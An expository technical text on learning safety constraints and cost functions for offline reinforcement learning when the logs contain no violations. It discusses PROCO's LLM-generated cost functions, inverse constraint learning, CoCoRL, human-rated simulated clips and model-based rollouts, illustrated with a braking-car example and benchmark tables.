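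The threshold determines how often this happens. In Kang and colleagues' example runs, the hopping robot fell over with the loosest threshold, reached its goal with a medium one and stood still with the strictest. Standing still is familiar and safe but accomplishes nothing. In the block task, Seo and colleagues tried a version of UNISafe that did not separate missing data from ordinary noise. Its failure rate was 18% instead of 20%, but it ran out of time in 28% of attempts instead of 8%.

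Too much caution can even make a system less safe. Tabbara and Sibai tested an extreme version of the in-distribution barrier that labelled every state reached by a random action as unsafe. On Swimmer, this version raised the average cost per episode from 30 to over 130. A filter with a badly placed boundary overrides some actions that were safe.

### When the familiar state is already doomed

If an in-distribution barrier is trained on a log that contains only cable runs, training makes B positive for the state at 6 m because that state is in the log. It also makes the filter accept holding the speed at 7 m, because that is the only action recorded there.

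Full braking at 7 m has a low density under the cloned policy. It would take the car to about 6 m at 9.5 m/s, and the method labels that state unsafe. The same happens at 12 m, where braking would still prevent a crash. The filter could override a braking command there and keep the car at full speed. Once the car reaches 6 m at that speed, no action can prevent the crash, yet the barrier rates the state as safe.

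Castañeda and colleagues assume that the log contains no state from which failure is already inevitable, and their experiments satisfy this assumption. The round robot's controller sets its velocity directly, so momentum cannot carry it into the obstacle. For the driving task, they collected the data by hand to make sure that no run was bound to hit a wall. Their low collision rates therefore don't apply to logs in which operators intervened to prevent failures.

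Methods that look further ahead are more likely to reject a state where the log ends. If the log stops at 6 m, every continuation from there is unfamiliar, so an accurate Lyapunov density model would give that state a bad score. UNISafe could reject it for the same reason. But no row in the log starts at 6 m, so both methods depend on how their networks extrapolate. Discounting can also hide danger several steps ahead. Kang and colleagues used γ = 0.9 for the diabetic patient, which reduces the score of an unfamiliar step seven steps ahead to 48% of its full value.

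Even perfect look-ahead fails if the operators recorded the rescues as ordinary steps, because the world model then confidently predicts stopping in the cable as a familiar transition.

Counting the safe steps after each state can remove some of these errors before training. An operator who kept only the states that this count proves feasible would keep the whole careful run and discard the whole cable run. The 6 m state at full speed would then be unfamiliar, so a filter that treats unfamiliar states as unsafe would correctly reject it.

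## Where a cost function can come from when the log has no violations

In a log with no violations, the recorded costs don't show which unfamiliar states are dangerous and which are harmless, so that information has to come from another source. Researchers have used written safety rules, the choices of the people who produced the data, and human judgements of simulated behaviour.

### Turning a written rule into code

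An organisation can usually describe an accident even if it has never recorded one. The car's operators, for example, know that it must not hit the wall. PROCO, the method that Xue and colleagues designed for safe-only data, uses a large language model to convert such a description into a cost function. It then uses that function to label both the log and short simulated continuations of it.

The prompt contains three things:

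- a description of what each number in the robot's observation means;
- the safety rule in plain English;
- an instruction to write a Python function that returns 0 for a safe observation and 1 for an unsafe one, and to count some near-violations as unsafe too.

Xue and colleagues don't trust the first answer. They test each function on recorded data as follows:

1. Run it on 100 unsafe samples kept aside for the task. It must flag every one.
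2. Run it on the safe data. It must flag between 10% and 30% of the samples.
3. If it fails either check, send the result back to the language model and ask for a more conservative or less conservative version.
4. If no version passes within ten queries, use the one that did best on the unsafe samples and came closest to the 10–30% range.

The full ten rounds take about 12 minutes.

The cost function is deliberately cautious because PROCO predicts continuations with a learned model whose errors accumulate. A warning is more reliable when the model needs fewer steps to reach a flagged state. Taken literally, the car's rule covers only states past the face of the wall, and a fully braking car that starts 6 m away gets there on the eighth step. If the function flags everything within 3 m of the wall, the car reaches the flagged zone on the fourth step.

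However, the margin also rules out some safe states. The car must now stop 3 m short of the wall, so at full speed it must start braking at least 13 m away. The state at 12 m therefore counts as infeasible, although the driver in the careful run stopped safely from there.

### Three attempts at one function

In the harder Push task, the rule covers hazards within 0.3 m and contact with pillars. The robot detects objects through rings of 16 radar readings, one for every 22.5 degrees. An object d metres away gives a reading of (3 − d)/3, up to a range of 3 m, so a hazard at 0.3 m gives a reading of 0.90. Xue and colleagues show the three versions of the cost function that OpenAI's o4-mini wrote.

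| Version | Hazard counts as unsafe within | Pillar counts as unsafe within | Safe data flagged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 m | 0.45 m | 2% | Too lenient |
| 2 | 0.60 m | 0.75 m | 40% | Too strict |
| 3 | 0.45 m | 0.60 m | 10–30%, as the check requires | Accepted |

The pillar threshold depends on a detail that a person put into the prompt, so part of the safety knowledge comes from whoever describes the observations. The robot has no collision sensor, and its radar never reads a distance of zero on contact because a pillar has a radius of up to about 0.3 m. Without this information, a programmer could reasonably code "touching" as a distance of zero, and no collision would ever trigger the test.

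A function can also implement the rule correctly and still miss violations. In the Walker2d velocity task, the speed limit is 2.3415. The model's first version flagged anything within 5% of that limit but caught only 98 of the 100 unsafe samples. A 10% margin caught 99, and the model then widened the margin to 15%. The misses came from a limitation of the sensor data that the written rule would not have revealed. The observation holds the speed at the end of a step, and the robot may have moved faster during the step.

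### How much the checks matter

The feedback had a large effect on safety. The table gives averages over the 17 benchmark tasks. Cost is again divided by 10, so a policy passes if the result is 1 or below.

| Maximum feedback rounds | Mean cost | Mean reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.45 | 0.15 |
| 1 | 1.35 | 0.16 |
| 5 | 0.90 | 0.14 |
| 10 | 0.60 | 0.14 |

The policy passed eight tasks without feedback and 15 with ten rounds of feedback. Results on individual tasks were much less steady. On the harder Car Push task, the cost rose from 1.19 to 2.64 to 3.77 and then fell to 0.04, so one good or bad cost function can decide the outcome.

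Mean cost also varied with the language model, from 0.60 with o4-mini and 0.61 with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.97 with DeepSeek R1. All three models date from 2025, so these figures are weak evidence about current ones. Leaving the request for caution out of the prompt raised the mean cost to 1.51, while leaving out the customary "you are an expert Python coder" raised it only to 0.68.

These main experiments use some violations. PROCO trains its policy and value functions without the 100 unsafe samples, but it uses those samples to help choose the cost function for that training. The experiment without feedback removed both the unsafe-data and safe-data checks, so it doesn't show how much the unsafe samples contributed. An operator with no recorded violations would have only the 10–30% check, and it is unclear whether that check alone would have led to a wide enough margin for Walker2d.

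The 10–30% range also ties the margin to the driver's behavior in the log rather than to the hazard. In the careful run, the car stops 2 m from the wall, and flagging 10–30% of the run's 20 rows requires a margin of roughly 2.1 to 3.2 m. If the driver always stopped 10 m short, the same check would require a margin of more than 10 m. A cautious log therefore produces an over-cautious cost function unless somebody adjusts the range.

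Xue and colleagues also note that the function can only use quantities that the observation contains or implies, and that the method doesn't extend to camera images. They point out that an engineer, rather than a language model, could write the function and revise it after the same checks. For a rule as short as "stay 0.3 m away", having an engineer write the code, or at least read it, seems a sensible precaution.

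### Inferring the rule from what people avoid

Some rules are hard to write down. Most drivers know when they are tailgating, but few could give a formula for it. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (Yang and Sibai, 2025) uses this example to motivate *inverse constraint learning*, which infers a constraint from the behaviour of people who respect it. The method treats behaviour as probably forbidden if it would have earned more reward but skilled people never chose it.

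Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018) gave an early version in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*. They assumed they knew what the demonstrators were trying to minimise and how the system moved. They generated trajectories that would have done better than the demonstrated ones, presumed these were unsafe, and searched for a forbidden region consistent with both sets.

Suppose the car has to get from a gate to a depot and loses a point for every metre. A lane through a yard is 100 m long, and the road around the yard is 250 m long. Every recorded driver takes the road and so loses 150 more points than they would in the lane. If the drivers are competent, something in the lane must be off limits.

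A driver's route may imply that some part of a lane is forbidden without showing which part. If the lane is divided into an entrance, a middle and an exit, seven combinations of forbidden stretches fit the data equally well: any one, any two, or all three. If another driver delivers a parcel near the entrance and returns the same way, the entrance must be allowed, and three combinations remain. A similar delivery near the exit leaves only the middle. Some methods therefore combine demonstrations of several tasks that share the same constraint.

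There may also be a 400 m track around the far side of the yard. Nobody uses it, but a driver would lose points by taking it even if it were perfectly safe, so the lack of traffic doesn't show whether it is safe. The absence of a behaviour is informative only if that behaviour would have earned the driver more points.

Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026), in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, note that researchers usually deal with this ambiguity by looking for the smallest set of constraints that explains the demonstrations. The smallest set can still be wrong. For example, an algorithm might forbid only the entrance to the lane when the danger is in the middle. The car would still take the road to the depot, so nobody would notice the mistake until someone gave it a delivery from the depot to the middle of the lane and it drove straight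 there.

### The learning loop and what it needs

Yang and Sibai describe the usual procedure as a loop:

1. Start without a constraint and find the policy that earns the most reward. In the example, it takes the lane.
2. Train a classifier to separate the states this policy visits from those the demonstrators visited, and treat its output as the constraint.
3. Find the best policy under the new constraint, and repeat until its behaviour matches the demonstrations.

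Yang and Sibai build on a proof that, with an ideal algorithm and sufficiently varied demonstrations, the learned constraint covers every state from which failure is unavoidable, which is more than a written rule contains. Good drivers avoid being 6 m from the wall at full speed just as they avoid the wall itself, so the inferred constraint would mark such safe-but-infeasible states directly, without simulated continuations.

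They tested their version on four simulated systems: a point robot and a car that each had to get around a circular obstacle, an inverted pendulum with a forbidden range of states, and a quadrotor that had to stay off the ground. They generated the expert demonstrations with a known barrier function, which also gave them the true safety labels. They then used the inferred constraint to label new simulated trajectories and trained a barrier function on those labels.

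The resulting filters did better than the in-distribution barrier and another method that treats the edge of the demonstrations as unsafe, and about as well as a filter trained on the true labels. But Yang and Sibai also gave their method the system's exact dynamics and the controller that the expert would have followed if safety were no concern. Knowing that controller makes it much easier to infer what the expert avoided.

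The classifier was trained towards −1 for expert states and +1 for the learned policy's states, and a state counted as unsafe if its score was above a cutoff. The cutoff was 0.6 for the point robot and the quadrotor, 0.4 for the car and 0.3 for the pendulum. It would be hard to choose in practice, because an operator without labelled violations has no direct way to tell which value is right.

Steps 1 and 3 of the loop also need the demonstrators' reward function and a way to run new policies, neither of which a fixed log supplies. Yang and Sibai run new policies in a simulator. SafeQIL, the method of Papadopoulos and Vouros, also needs new interaction with the environment in addition to demonstrations. Offline, a learned model of the environment would have to replace the simulator, and its errors would carry over into the constraint.

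Papadopoulos and Vouros designed SafeQIL to avoid two opposite mistakes. Some earlier methods estimate how likely each step is to be safe and multiply the estimates over the trajectory. With 100 steps at 99% each, the product is 37%, so an ordinary trajectory can look dangerous. Conversely, a step that the classifier rates at about 50% can still look attractive if its reward is high. SafeQIL judges steps individually and discourages assigning any unfamiliar state a higher value than the most similar demonstrated state.

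### What safe demonstrations can guarantee

Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*, get a stronger result from weaker assumptions. They don't need to know what the demonstrators were trying to achieve, and the demonstrators don't have to be good at their tasks, as long as they stay within the safety limits.

Their method, CoCoRL, summarises each demonstrator by a short list of expected totals, f(π), such as the time spent close to another car and the time spent above a certain speed. It assumes that every hidden cost is a weighted sum of these quantities. With weights φ, the expected total cost of a policy is

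J(π) = φ · f(π).

Suppose demonstrators π₁ and π₂ both stay within a limit ξ, and the totals of a new policy π lie between theirs, so that f(π) = λf(π₁) + (1 − λ)f(π₂) for some λ between 0 and 1. Then

J(π) = λJ(π₁) + (1 − λ)J(π₂) ≤ ξ.

The new policy is therefore safe, whatever the weights and the limit are. The same argument works for any number of demonstrators and constraints.

For example, one driver might spend 4 seconds per trip close to other cars and 0 seconds above the speed in question, while another spends 0 and 6 seconds. A policy with 2 and 3 seconds lies halfway between them and must be safe. A policy with 4 and 6 seconds might not be, because the hidden rule could be that the first number divided by 4, plus the second divided by 6, must not exceed 1. Both drivers would be exactly at that limit, and this policy would reach twice the limit.

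Lindner and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee a larger set of safe policies without further assumptions. For any policy outside these combinations, there are goals and constraints under which every demonstrator behaved optimally but that policy is forbidden. Additional safe demonstrations can enlarge the guaranteed set, but they can't establish that any policy outside it is safe.

The guarantee concerns expected totals, but it extends to hard constraints, because if every demonstrator has an expected cost of exactly zero, so does every combination. The assumption about weighted sums is more demanding. Suppose the only quantities in the car example are speed and distance from the wall. One driver spends half the time moving at 10 m/s, 40 m from the wall, and the other half at rest, 2 m from it. Another spends half the time at rest at 40 m and the other half moving at 10 m/s at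 2 m. Their averages are identical, but only the second is about to crash. Someone would have to think of adding a quantity to the list that combines speed and distance.

Rescues undermine the guarantee as well, because CoCoRL would accept a driver who always ends up in the arrester cable as a safe demonstrator.

Lindner and colleagues tested the method in simulation on 10 × 10 grids with 20 goal cells and 10 cells with a limit on how often the agent could visit them. Across 100 random seeds, the method consistently returned safe policies, as the theory predicts, but the methods that inferred a reward function with a built-in penalty did not.

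A later experiment used a driving simulator with a four-way intersection. CoCoRL learned constraints from left and right turns and applied them safely to driving straight on. It needed about 200 demonstrations to achieve a high return. When the search found no policy inside the guaranteed set, the car defaulted to standing still before the intersection. The penalty-based policies usually avoided crashes, but they ignored speed limits and the distance to other cars. All of the demonstrations were synthetic, so the experiment doesn't show whether real drivers would satisfy the assumptions.

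### Asking people about accidents that never happened

People can also recognise danger that they can't define and that nobody has recorded. ReQueST, a method introduced in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019), uses this ability. It learns a model of the environment from existing data, generates behaviour that never took place, and has a person label each step as good, unsafe or neutral. A reward model trained on these labels then guides the agent.

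Random clips would mostly be dull, so ReQueST searches for a trajectory τ that maximises

J(τ) + λ log p(τ).

J measures how useful the person's answer would be, and p is the probability of the trajectory under the learned model. A large λ keeps the clip realistic. Reddy and colleagues used four versions of J, which look for:

- behaviour on which several copies of the reward model disagree;
- behaviour with the highest predicted reward, to catch cases where the model wrongly approves of something;
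- behaviour with the lowest predicted reward, to collect examples of danger;
- behaviour unlike anything labelled so far.

ReQueST's clearest safety result came from a simple navigation task. The agent trained in one corner of a map and then started from the opposite corner, next to a trap. ReQueST's reward model identified all the unsafe states, and the agent never entered the trap. Methods that collected labels only for states reached during training never learned about the trap, and their agents failed 75% of the time.

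But a program with the right answers stood in for the person, and the method could query any point on the map, reachable or not. Reddy and colleagues designed this task so that unrealistic queries would be the most useful. In a car-racing game with images, the best results came from querying only situations that were possible under the learned model.

### The test with real people

*Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022) replaced the simulated users with contractors. The agent saw a 3D arena from a first-person view and had to collect three apples without falling off the edge. Twenty contractors spent 160 hours in total exploring the arena, which produced about 10 million frames for the learned simulator. Contractors then spent 10 hours, one at a time, watching simulated clips and drawing a curve for each that rated every moment from −1 to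 1, with negative values near the edge.

The method led to between 3 and 20 times fewer falls during training than a conventional reinforcement learning agent, which fell more than 900 times even in its best case. All of the method's training falls were slips by the contractors. Its agent ate two of the three apples on average, while the conventional agent ate all three.

Another comparison by Rahtz and colleagues is more relevant to violation-free logs. They removed every exploratory run that contained a fall, trained a new simulator on the rest and collected new ratings. The agent's safety did not change significantly, so people could apparently teach it to avoid the edge even though neither the data nor the simulator contained any falls.

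However, the contractors had deliberately explored the arena thoroughly, so the log included states near the edge. Rahtz and colleagues acknowledge that the method relies to some extent on such near-unsafe states. A robot holding a porcelain cup above a stone floor goes from safe to unsafe almost instantly, so a log of successful grips contains few intermediate states for people to rate. Rahtz and colleagues suggest recording dropped plastic cups instead.

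Later work has tried to reduce this effort. MoP-RL kept ReQueST's cycle of generating clips and collecting answers, but had people compare clips. *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues, 2026) criticises this cycle as slow and expensive, because a person has to wait while the computer searches for the next question. In the paper's method, DROPJ, a person plays inside the learned simulator for a few minutes and may crash as often as they like. People then compare pairs of clips from these sessions and say whether safety was the reason for their choice.

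The reason for a preference changes its training target. In an example from Kazantzidis and colleagues, an ordinary preference has a target probability of 0.75, and a preference based on safety has a target of 1. Under the standard preference model, 0.75 corresponds to a difference in total reward of ln 3, or about 1.1. No finite difference reaches a target of 1, so training keeps pushing the unsafe clip's reward down. In tests with real users on a car-racing game with potholes and other cars, generating clips by play greatly reduced the amount of computation. Using the safety reasons could make the deployed agent significantly safer, but sometimes worsened its performance or another aspect of safety.

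### When the source is wrong

Each source can produce a cost function that looks reasonable and is wrong, but the errors have different consequences.

| Source | Example of an error | Effect on the cost function | What could reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written rule | The rule omits a hazard | The hazard looks safe | A recorded violation or near miss involving that hazard |
| Demonstrators' choices | They avoided a place for another reason | A safe place looks forbidden | Asking them, or a demonstration that passes through it |
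| Judged simulations | The simulator shows the wrong outcome | Danger looks safe, or the reverse | Real data from the same situation |

Suppose the car's written rule covers the wall but not a van parked beside the track. The generated cost function then returns 0 when the car hits the van. PROCO's check on safe data won't help, because widening the margin around the wall can be enough to bring the flagged share to 10%. The check on unsafe samples helps only if one of them is a collision with the van.

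If the drivers avoided the lane through the yard because it was muddy, inverse constraint learning would still forbid it. The car would drive an extra 150 m per trip but remain safe. Yang and Sibai describe this outcome as a conservative estimate of the true constraint. The opposite mistake, allowing something unsafe, is more dangerous. If the drivers habitually tailgated and had been lucky enough not to crash so far, the algorithm would learn that tailgating is allowed.

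An unrealistic simulator can make safe situations look dangerous or dangerous ones look safe. Rahtz and colleagues found that their simulator generated dangerous blocks in arbitrary places if the real ones were not visible at the start, which could cause false alarms. The opposite error occurs if the car's simulator overestimates the brakes and slows the car by 10 m/s every second instead of 5. A simulated car that brakes from 6 m then stops 1 m short of the wall, while the real car would hit it. A person who watches the clip will correctly rate it as safe, and more ratings of such clips would only make the cost function more confident in the wrong prediction for the real car.

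Good average accuracy doesn't rule this out. In the survey *Towards Safe World Models*, Yu (2026) stresses that predictive accuracy alone cannot establish safety, because prediction errors can lead to unsafe decisions. If hard braking makes up a thousandth of the log, a simulator can get it badly wrong and still predict the rest almost perfectly.

Comparing the sources can expose some of these errors. For example, if the written rule permits the lane but every driver takes the long road, either the rule is incomplete or the drivers had another reason. Someone can ask the drivers why before the car tries the lane.

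## Generating violations with a learned model

A cost function can flag the last few metres before the wall as dangerous. But if every recorded run ends at 6 m, no recorded state lies in the flagged zone, and the cost column still contains only zeros. The second half of PROCO therefore learns a model of the environment from the log, simulates short continuations of the recorded runs, called *rollouts*, and trains a feasible value function on the violations they contain.

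### From the log to simulated violations

Once the cost function is ready, Xue and colleagues proceed as follows:

1. Train seven neural networks to predict the next state from the current state and action, each with a mean and a spread. Test them on a fifth of the log held back from training, and keep the five most accurate.
2. Draw 50,000 states from the log. In each one, let the current policy choose an action, add random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, and predict the next state with one of the five networks, picked at random. Do this ten times.
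3. Keep a rollout only if it reaches a state that the cost function flags. One flagged prediction among the five networks is enough.
4. Run the cost function over the log as well. Set h to a positive value h_max in every flagged state and to h_min, which is zero or negative, in every other state.
5. Train the feasible value function on the log and the kept rollouts together.
6. Train the reward values and the policy on the log alone, using the feasible values to decide which recorded actions to imitate.

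Steps 2 and 3 repeat periodically as the policy changes, but they take little time. On one graphics card, all the rollouts for a task took about two minutes, compared with 35 minutes for training the networks and almost two hours for training the policy.

Step 6 keeps the networks' errors out of the reward estimates, but it also prevents the simulated violations from giving the policy a safer action that the log lacks. They can still show that a recorded action is dangerous. If the log contains only cable runs, the only recorded action at 12 m is to hold the speed, so the policy would have nothing else to copy even with a perfect feasible value function.

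### Reverse expectile regression

To keep unfamiliar actions out of the minimum that defines V_h, PROCO uses the same form of expectile regression as FISOR. Zheng and colleagues call it *reverse expectile regression*. It chooses V_h(s) to minimise the average of

L(u) = |τ − 1(u > 0)| u²,  with u = Q_h(s, a) − V_h(s).

Here 1(u > 0) equals 1 if u is positive and 0 otherwise, and τ is a setting between 0.5 and 1. With τ = 0.9, the squared error has a weight of 0.1 for actions whose Q_h lies above V_h and 0.9 for actions whose Q_h lies below it, which moves V_h toward the lower Q_h values.

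Suppose half the actions in a state have a Q_h of −1 and the other half have a Q_h of +1. Ordinary least squares would give V_h = 0. Reverse expectile regression with τ = 0.9 gives −0.8, so the state counts as feasible, as it should if a safe action exists. V_h would become positive only if more than 90% of the examples had a value of +1.

As τ approaches 1, V_h approaches the lowest value in the data. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance* (2026) relies on this property to learn safety values for vehicles from a large dataset of extreme driving. But when τ is high, a single action with a mistakenly low Q_h can make a dangerous state look feasible. Zheng and colleagues found that higher values of τ led to bolder policies and settled on 0.9. Xue and colleagues used 0.9 for the navigation tasks and 0.95 for the velocity tasks.

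PROCO keeps only rollouts that contain a violation, so they supply mostly high values. The low values come from the recorded actions. If the log contains a safe action at a state, reverse expectile regression can still recover that action's low value, even when many simulated actions there lead to violations.

### The worst of five predictions

For a recorded step, PROCO uses the ordinary feasible Bellman operator with the recorded next state. For a simulated step, it uses a more cautious version:

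Q_h(s, a) = (1 − γ) h(s) + γ max{h(s), max over s′ of V_h(s′)},

where s′ ranges over the next states that the five networks predict. Suppose the cost function flags everything within 4 m of the wall. Four networks predict that the car will be at 4.1 m after the next step, and the fifth predicts 3.9 m. The operator uses the fifth prediction, so this action counts as a violation.

Xue and colleagues prove that repeated updates with this operator converge to a single answer, which is never lower than the answer any of the five networks would give alone. Disagreement between the networks can therefore make a state look more dangerous but never safer.

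The same kind of recursion shows how strongly a future violation affects the present. In a violating state, Q_h is at least (1 − γ)h_max + γh_max = h_max. One step earlier, where h is still h_min, it is at least (1 − γ)h_min + γh_max, or h_min + γ(h_max − h_min). Repeating this for t steps gives

Q_h ≥ h_min + γᵗ (h_max − h_min).

For the car at 6 m, let h be −1 before the wall and +1 beyond it. Full braking delays the crash longest, until the eighth step, so t = 8. With γ = 0.99, the bound is −1 + 2 × 0.923, or about 0.85. This is positive, so the state correctly counts as infeasible.

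With γ = 0.9, the same calculation gives −0.14. In this example the bound equals the exact value, because full braking is the best available action. The car is certain to crash, but its state is classified as feasible even with perfect predictions and unlimited data. With these values of h, the feasibility check misses every crash more than six steps away when the discount factor is 0.9, but only those more than 68 steps away when it is 0.99.

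Zheng and colleagues note that the discounted value matches the true feasible value only as γ approaches 1. Wang and Zhang cite the same problem in arguing for their layered method. They say discounting gives distant dangers less weight and leaves a smaller margin for telling feasible states from infeasible ones, whereas the labels in their method stay at 0 or 1 for any horizon.

A cautious cost function reduces the effect of discounting because the car reaches the flagged zone sooner. The table gives the value of the 6 m state under full braking.

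| Zone that counts as unsafe | Steps until the car enters it | Value with γ = 0.99 | Value with γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beyond the wall | 8 | 0.85 | −0.14 |
| Within 3 m of the wall | 4 | 0.92 | 0.31 |
| Within 4 m of the wall | 3 | 0.94 | 0.46 |

A larger h_max has a similar effect. With FOCAL's values of h = −1 and 25, the 6 m state would have a value of about 10 even with γ = 0.9 and no safety margin. But false alarms would also count for more. With τ = 0.9, V_h would become positive once about 26% of the examples had a value of 25, whereas 90% would be needed if that value were 1.

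### What the theory assumes about the model

Xue and colleagues prove two results about infeasible states, both using their earlier assumption that every infeasible state leads to a violation within H* steps.

The stronger result also assumes that the true next state is always among the networks' predictions. Under this assumption, every action in every infeasible state has a positive Q_h if γ is large enough. The proof follows every combination of predictions until step H*. With five networks and eight steps, there are 5⁸ = 390,625 branches for each sequence of actions. One branch must match the true trajectory and therefore contain the real crash.

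Xue and colleagues acknowledge that real models rarely meet this condition. The networks all train on the same log, so they can share a mistake, such as overestimating how well the brakes work. Taking the worst prediction doesn't help if all of them are too optimistic.

*When World Models Lie* (2026) proposes correcting such overconfidence by estimating the prediction error from new observations during deployment and adjusting the safety values accordingly. A method that only has a fixed log can't make this correction during training.

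The weaker result allows for errors. It assumes that each predicted step differs from the true one by at most δ, and that similar distributions of states have similar average violations, with a constant K linking the two. The bound for an infeasible state then becomes

Q_h ≥ (1 − γᵗ) h_min + γᵗ E[h(sₜ)] − γᵗ t K δ,

where t is the step, up to H*, at which the expected violation E[h(sₜ)] is highest. The last term is the price of model error, and it grows with the number of steps.

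If δ is measured as *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to any event, then K is 2 for h = ±1. With γ = 0.99 and the wall eight steps away, the 6 m state is guaranteed a positive value if δ is below 0.057. If the flagged zone is three steps away, δ can be as high as 0.16. A 4 m margin therefore nearly triples the error the bound allows.

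However, the published theorem mistakenly treats δ as a total variation distance when it is defined by *KL divergence*, another measure of how far apart two distributions are. For small errors, KL divergence can be much smaller than total variation distance, so the theorem subtracts too little. For example, a fair coin and one that lands heads 60% of the time are 0.1 apart in total variation but only about 0.02 in KL divergence.

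Even the corrected bound is hard to apply to a system without randomness. The true next state is a single point, and a bell-shaped prediction assigns zero probability to any single point, so the total variation distance between them is 1 however accurate the prediction. The bound is more useful as a reason to keep the networks accurate and the flagged zone close than as a guarantee for a particular robot.

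### Scores with PROCO added

Xue and colleagues added PROCO to FISOR, CAPS and LSPC, three methods that had failed on the 17 safe-only logs. In an appendix, they also added PROCO's simulated data to CPQ, BCQ-Lagrangian and COptiDICE. Costs are again divided by 10, with a limit of 1.

| Method | Mean reward, without → with | Mean cost, without → with | Safe tasks, without → with |
|---|---|---|---|
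| FISOR | 0.50 → 0.14 | 10.70 → 0.60 | 0 → 15 |
| CAPS | 0.38 → 0.11 | 4.96 → 0.69 | 1 → 12 |
| LSPC | 0.38 → 0.19 | 6.99 → 1.44 | 2 → 8 |
| CPQ | 0.39 → 0.09 | 17.58 → 4.33 | 1 → 4 |
| BCQ-Lagrangian | 0.43 → 0.33 | 8.66 → 3.08 | 1 → 2 |
| COptiDICE | 0.26 → 0.25 | 3.37 → 2.95 | 1 → 1 |

The first three methods became much safer, and FISOR's cost fell on every task. On the easier Car Button task, for example, it dropped from 28.01 to 0.60. The other three methods, which use a budget for total cost instead of classifying states as feasible or infeasible, remained unsafe on most tasks.

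A mean cost of 0.60 still corresponds to a total cost of 6 per episode, so these policies don't meet a hard constraint. With PROCO, FISOR had a cost of 0.00 on only two tasks, HalfCheetah and Ant. Five of the 15 passes are also narrow, with a mean cost over the three training runs that was within one standard deviation of the limit.

The gain in safety comes with a large loss of reward. On a scale where 0 is the worst run in the dataset, plain behaviour cloning earned a reward of 0.36 on the same logs, more than twice as much as FISOR with PROCO. FISOR with PROCO earned 0.17 or less on 14 of the 17 tasks. CAPS with PROCO became safe on HalfCheetah by no longer performing the task, as its cost fell from 9.17 to 0.00 and its reward from 0.98 to 0.00.

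FISOR's original results, with real violations in the data, provide a useful yardstick. Zheng and colleagues used the same cost limit of 10 per episode and nine of the same tasks. The averages on those nine tasks are:

| Training data | Mean reward | Mean cost |
|---|---|---|
| Full logs with real violations | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| Safe-only logs with PROCO | 0.15 | 0.36 |

Training with simulated violations led to almost the same cost as training with real ones but half the reward. The reward fell most in Ant (from 0.89 to 0.52), HalfCheetah (from 0.89 to 0.48) and the easier Car Goal task (from 0.49 to 0.13). On the two Car Button tasks and Swimmer, FISOR earned almost no reward even with real violations. The studies ran separately, and the full logs also contain rewarding behaviour that the safe-only logs lack, so PROCO's caution may not explain the whole difference.

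### What the simulated violations contribute

Xue and colleagues removed parts of PROCO one at a time, with FISOR as the underlying method.

| Version | Mean reward | Mean cost | Safe tasks out of 17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete PROCO | 0.14 | 0.60 | 15 |
| New cost labels on the log, but no dynamics model | 0.19 | 1.27 | 7 |
| Rollouts, but no new cost labels on the log | 0.17 | 1.01 | 9 |
| No noise on the simulated actions | 0.14 | 0.86 | 10 |
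| Rollouts also train the reward values and policy | 0.05 | 0.58 | 13 |

Most of the improvement doesn't require a dynamics model. Applying the cautious cost function to the log alone cut FISOR's mean cost from 10.70 to 1.27, about 93% of the total reduction. Using rollouts without relabeling the log did slightly better, at 1.01. The two components seem to provide much of the same information, but the policy passed far more tasks with both.

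This overlap makes sense if the log contains states close to hazards, because the cost function can then flag some recorded states directly and the recursion carries the cost back to earlier states in the run. In the car's late run, the recorded braking takes the car from 9 m to within 4 m of the wall in six steps. With new labels, the 9 m state receives a positive value without any simulation.

The last row of the table supports the decision to train the reward values and policy on the log alone. Using the rollouts for everything left the cost almost unchanged but reduced the reward by nearly two-thirds. Xue and colleagues attribute this drop to model errors that disturbed the reward estimates.

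The amount of simulated data mattered less. Drawing 50,000 starting states twice instead of ten times gave a cost of 0.77 and a reward of 0.16. Drawing them five times gave a cost of 0.70 and the same reward.

Xue and colleagues also checked the feasible values directly by comparing their signs with those from the version of FISOR trained on additional unsafe data. The signs mostly matched, and PROCO almost never classified a state as feasible when the version trained on real violations classified it as infeasible. In the Ant Circle task, where FISOR alone had often crossed the boundaries, the policy trained with PROCO had no violations and performed about as well as the one trained on the extra data.

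The value function misses almost no dangers, which is encouraging but partly a result of the cautious cost function. A value function that labeled every state infeasible would also miss none. False alarms are the more likely error, which is consistent with the low rewards. The reference values also come from a neural network, so agreement with them is weaker evidence than agreement with the true feasible set would be.

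### One-step rollouts

In the theorems, a rollout from an infeasible state continues until it reaches a violation, which takes eight steps for the car at 6 m. In the reported experiments, however, PROCO's rollouts start from logged states and last one step. Beyond that step, information about a violation can reach earlier states only through recorded steps.

A log might contain only the careful run and the cable run, with every state within 4 m of the wall flagged. From 6 m at full speed, one simulated step takes the car to about 5 m. The cost function doesn't flag that state, so PROCO discards the rollout. The cable run has no recorded states within 4 m either, so it provides no warning, and the 6 m state can still look feasible.

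One-step rollouts would detect the danger only with a margin of at least 5 m. But the careful run ends with the car safely at rest 2 m from the wall, so any margin of 2 m or more would rule out that run too. With a margin just under 2 m, the rollouts from 6 m would need five steps to reach the flagged zone. For this log, only longer rollouts can reject the cable run and keep the careful one.

In the experiments, longer rollouts helped much less than this example suggests. The table separates the 12 navigation tasks from the five velocity tasks.

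| Rollout length | Mean cost, navigation | Mean cost, velocity | Safe tasks out of 17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 0.79 | 0.15 | 15 |
| 2 steps | 1.20 | 0.08 | 11 |
| 5 steps | 6.18 | 0.18 | 5 |

Rollout length hardly mattered on the velocity tasks, where the networks predict fairly accurately. With five-step rollouts, the learned policies were safe on every velocity task but unsafe on every navigation task. Xue and colleagues attribute this to accumulating prediction errors and recommend short rollouts when an accurate model is hard to learn.

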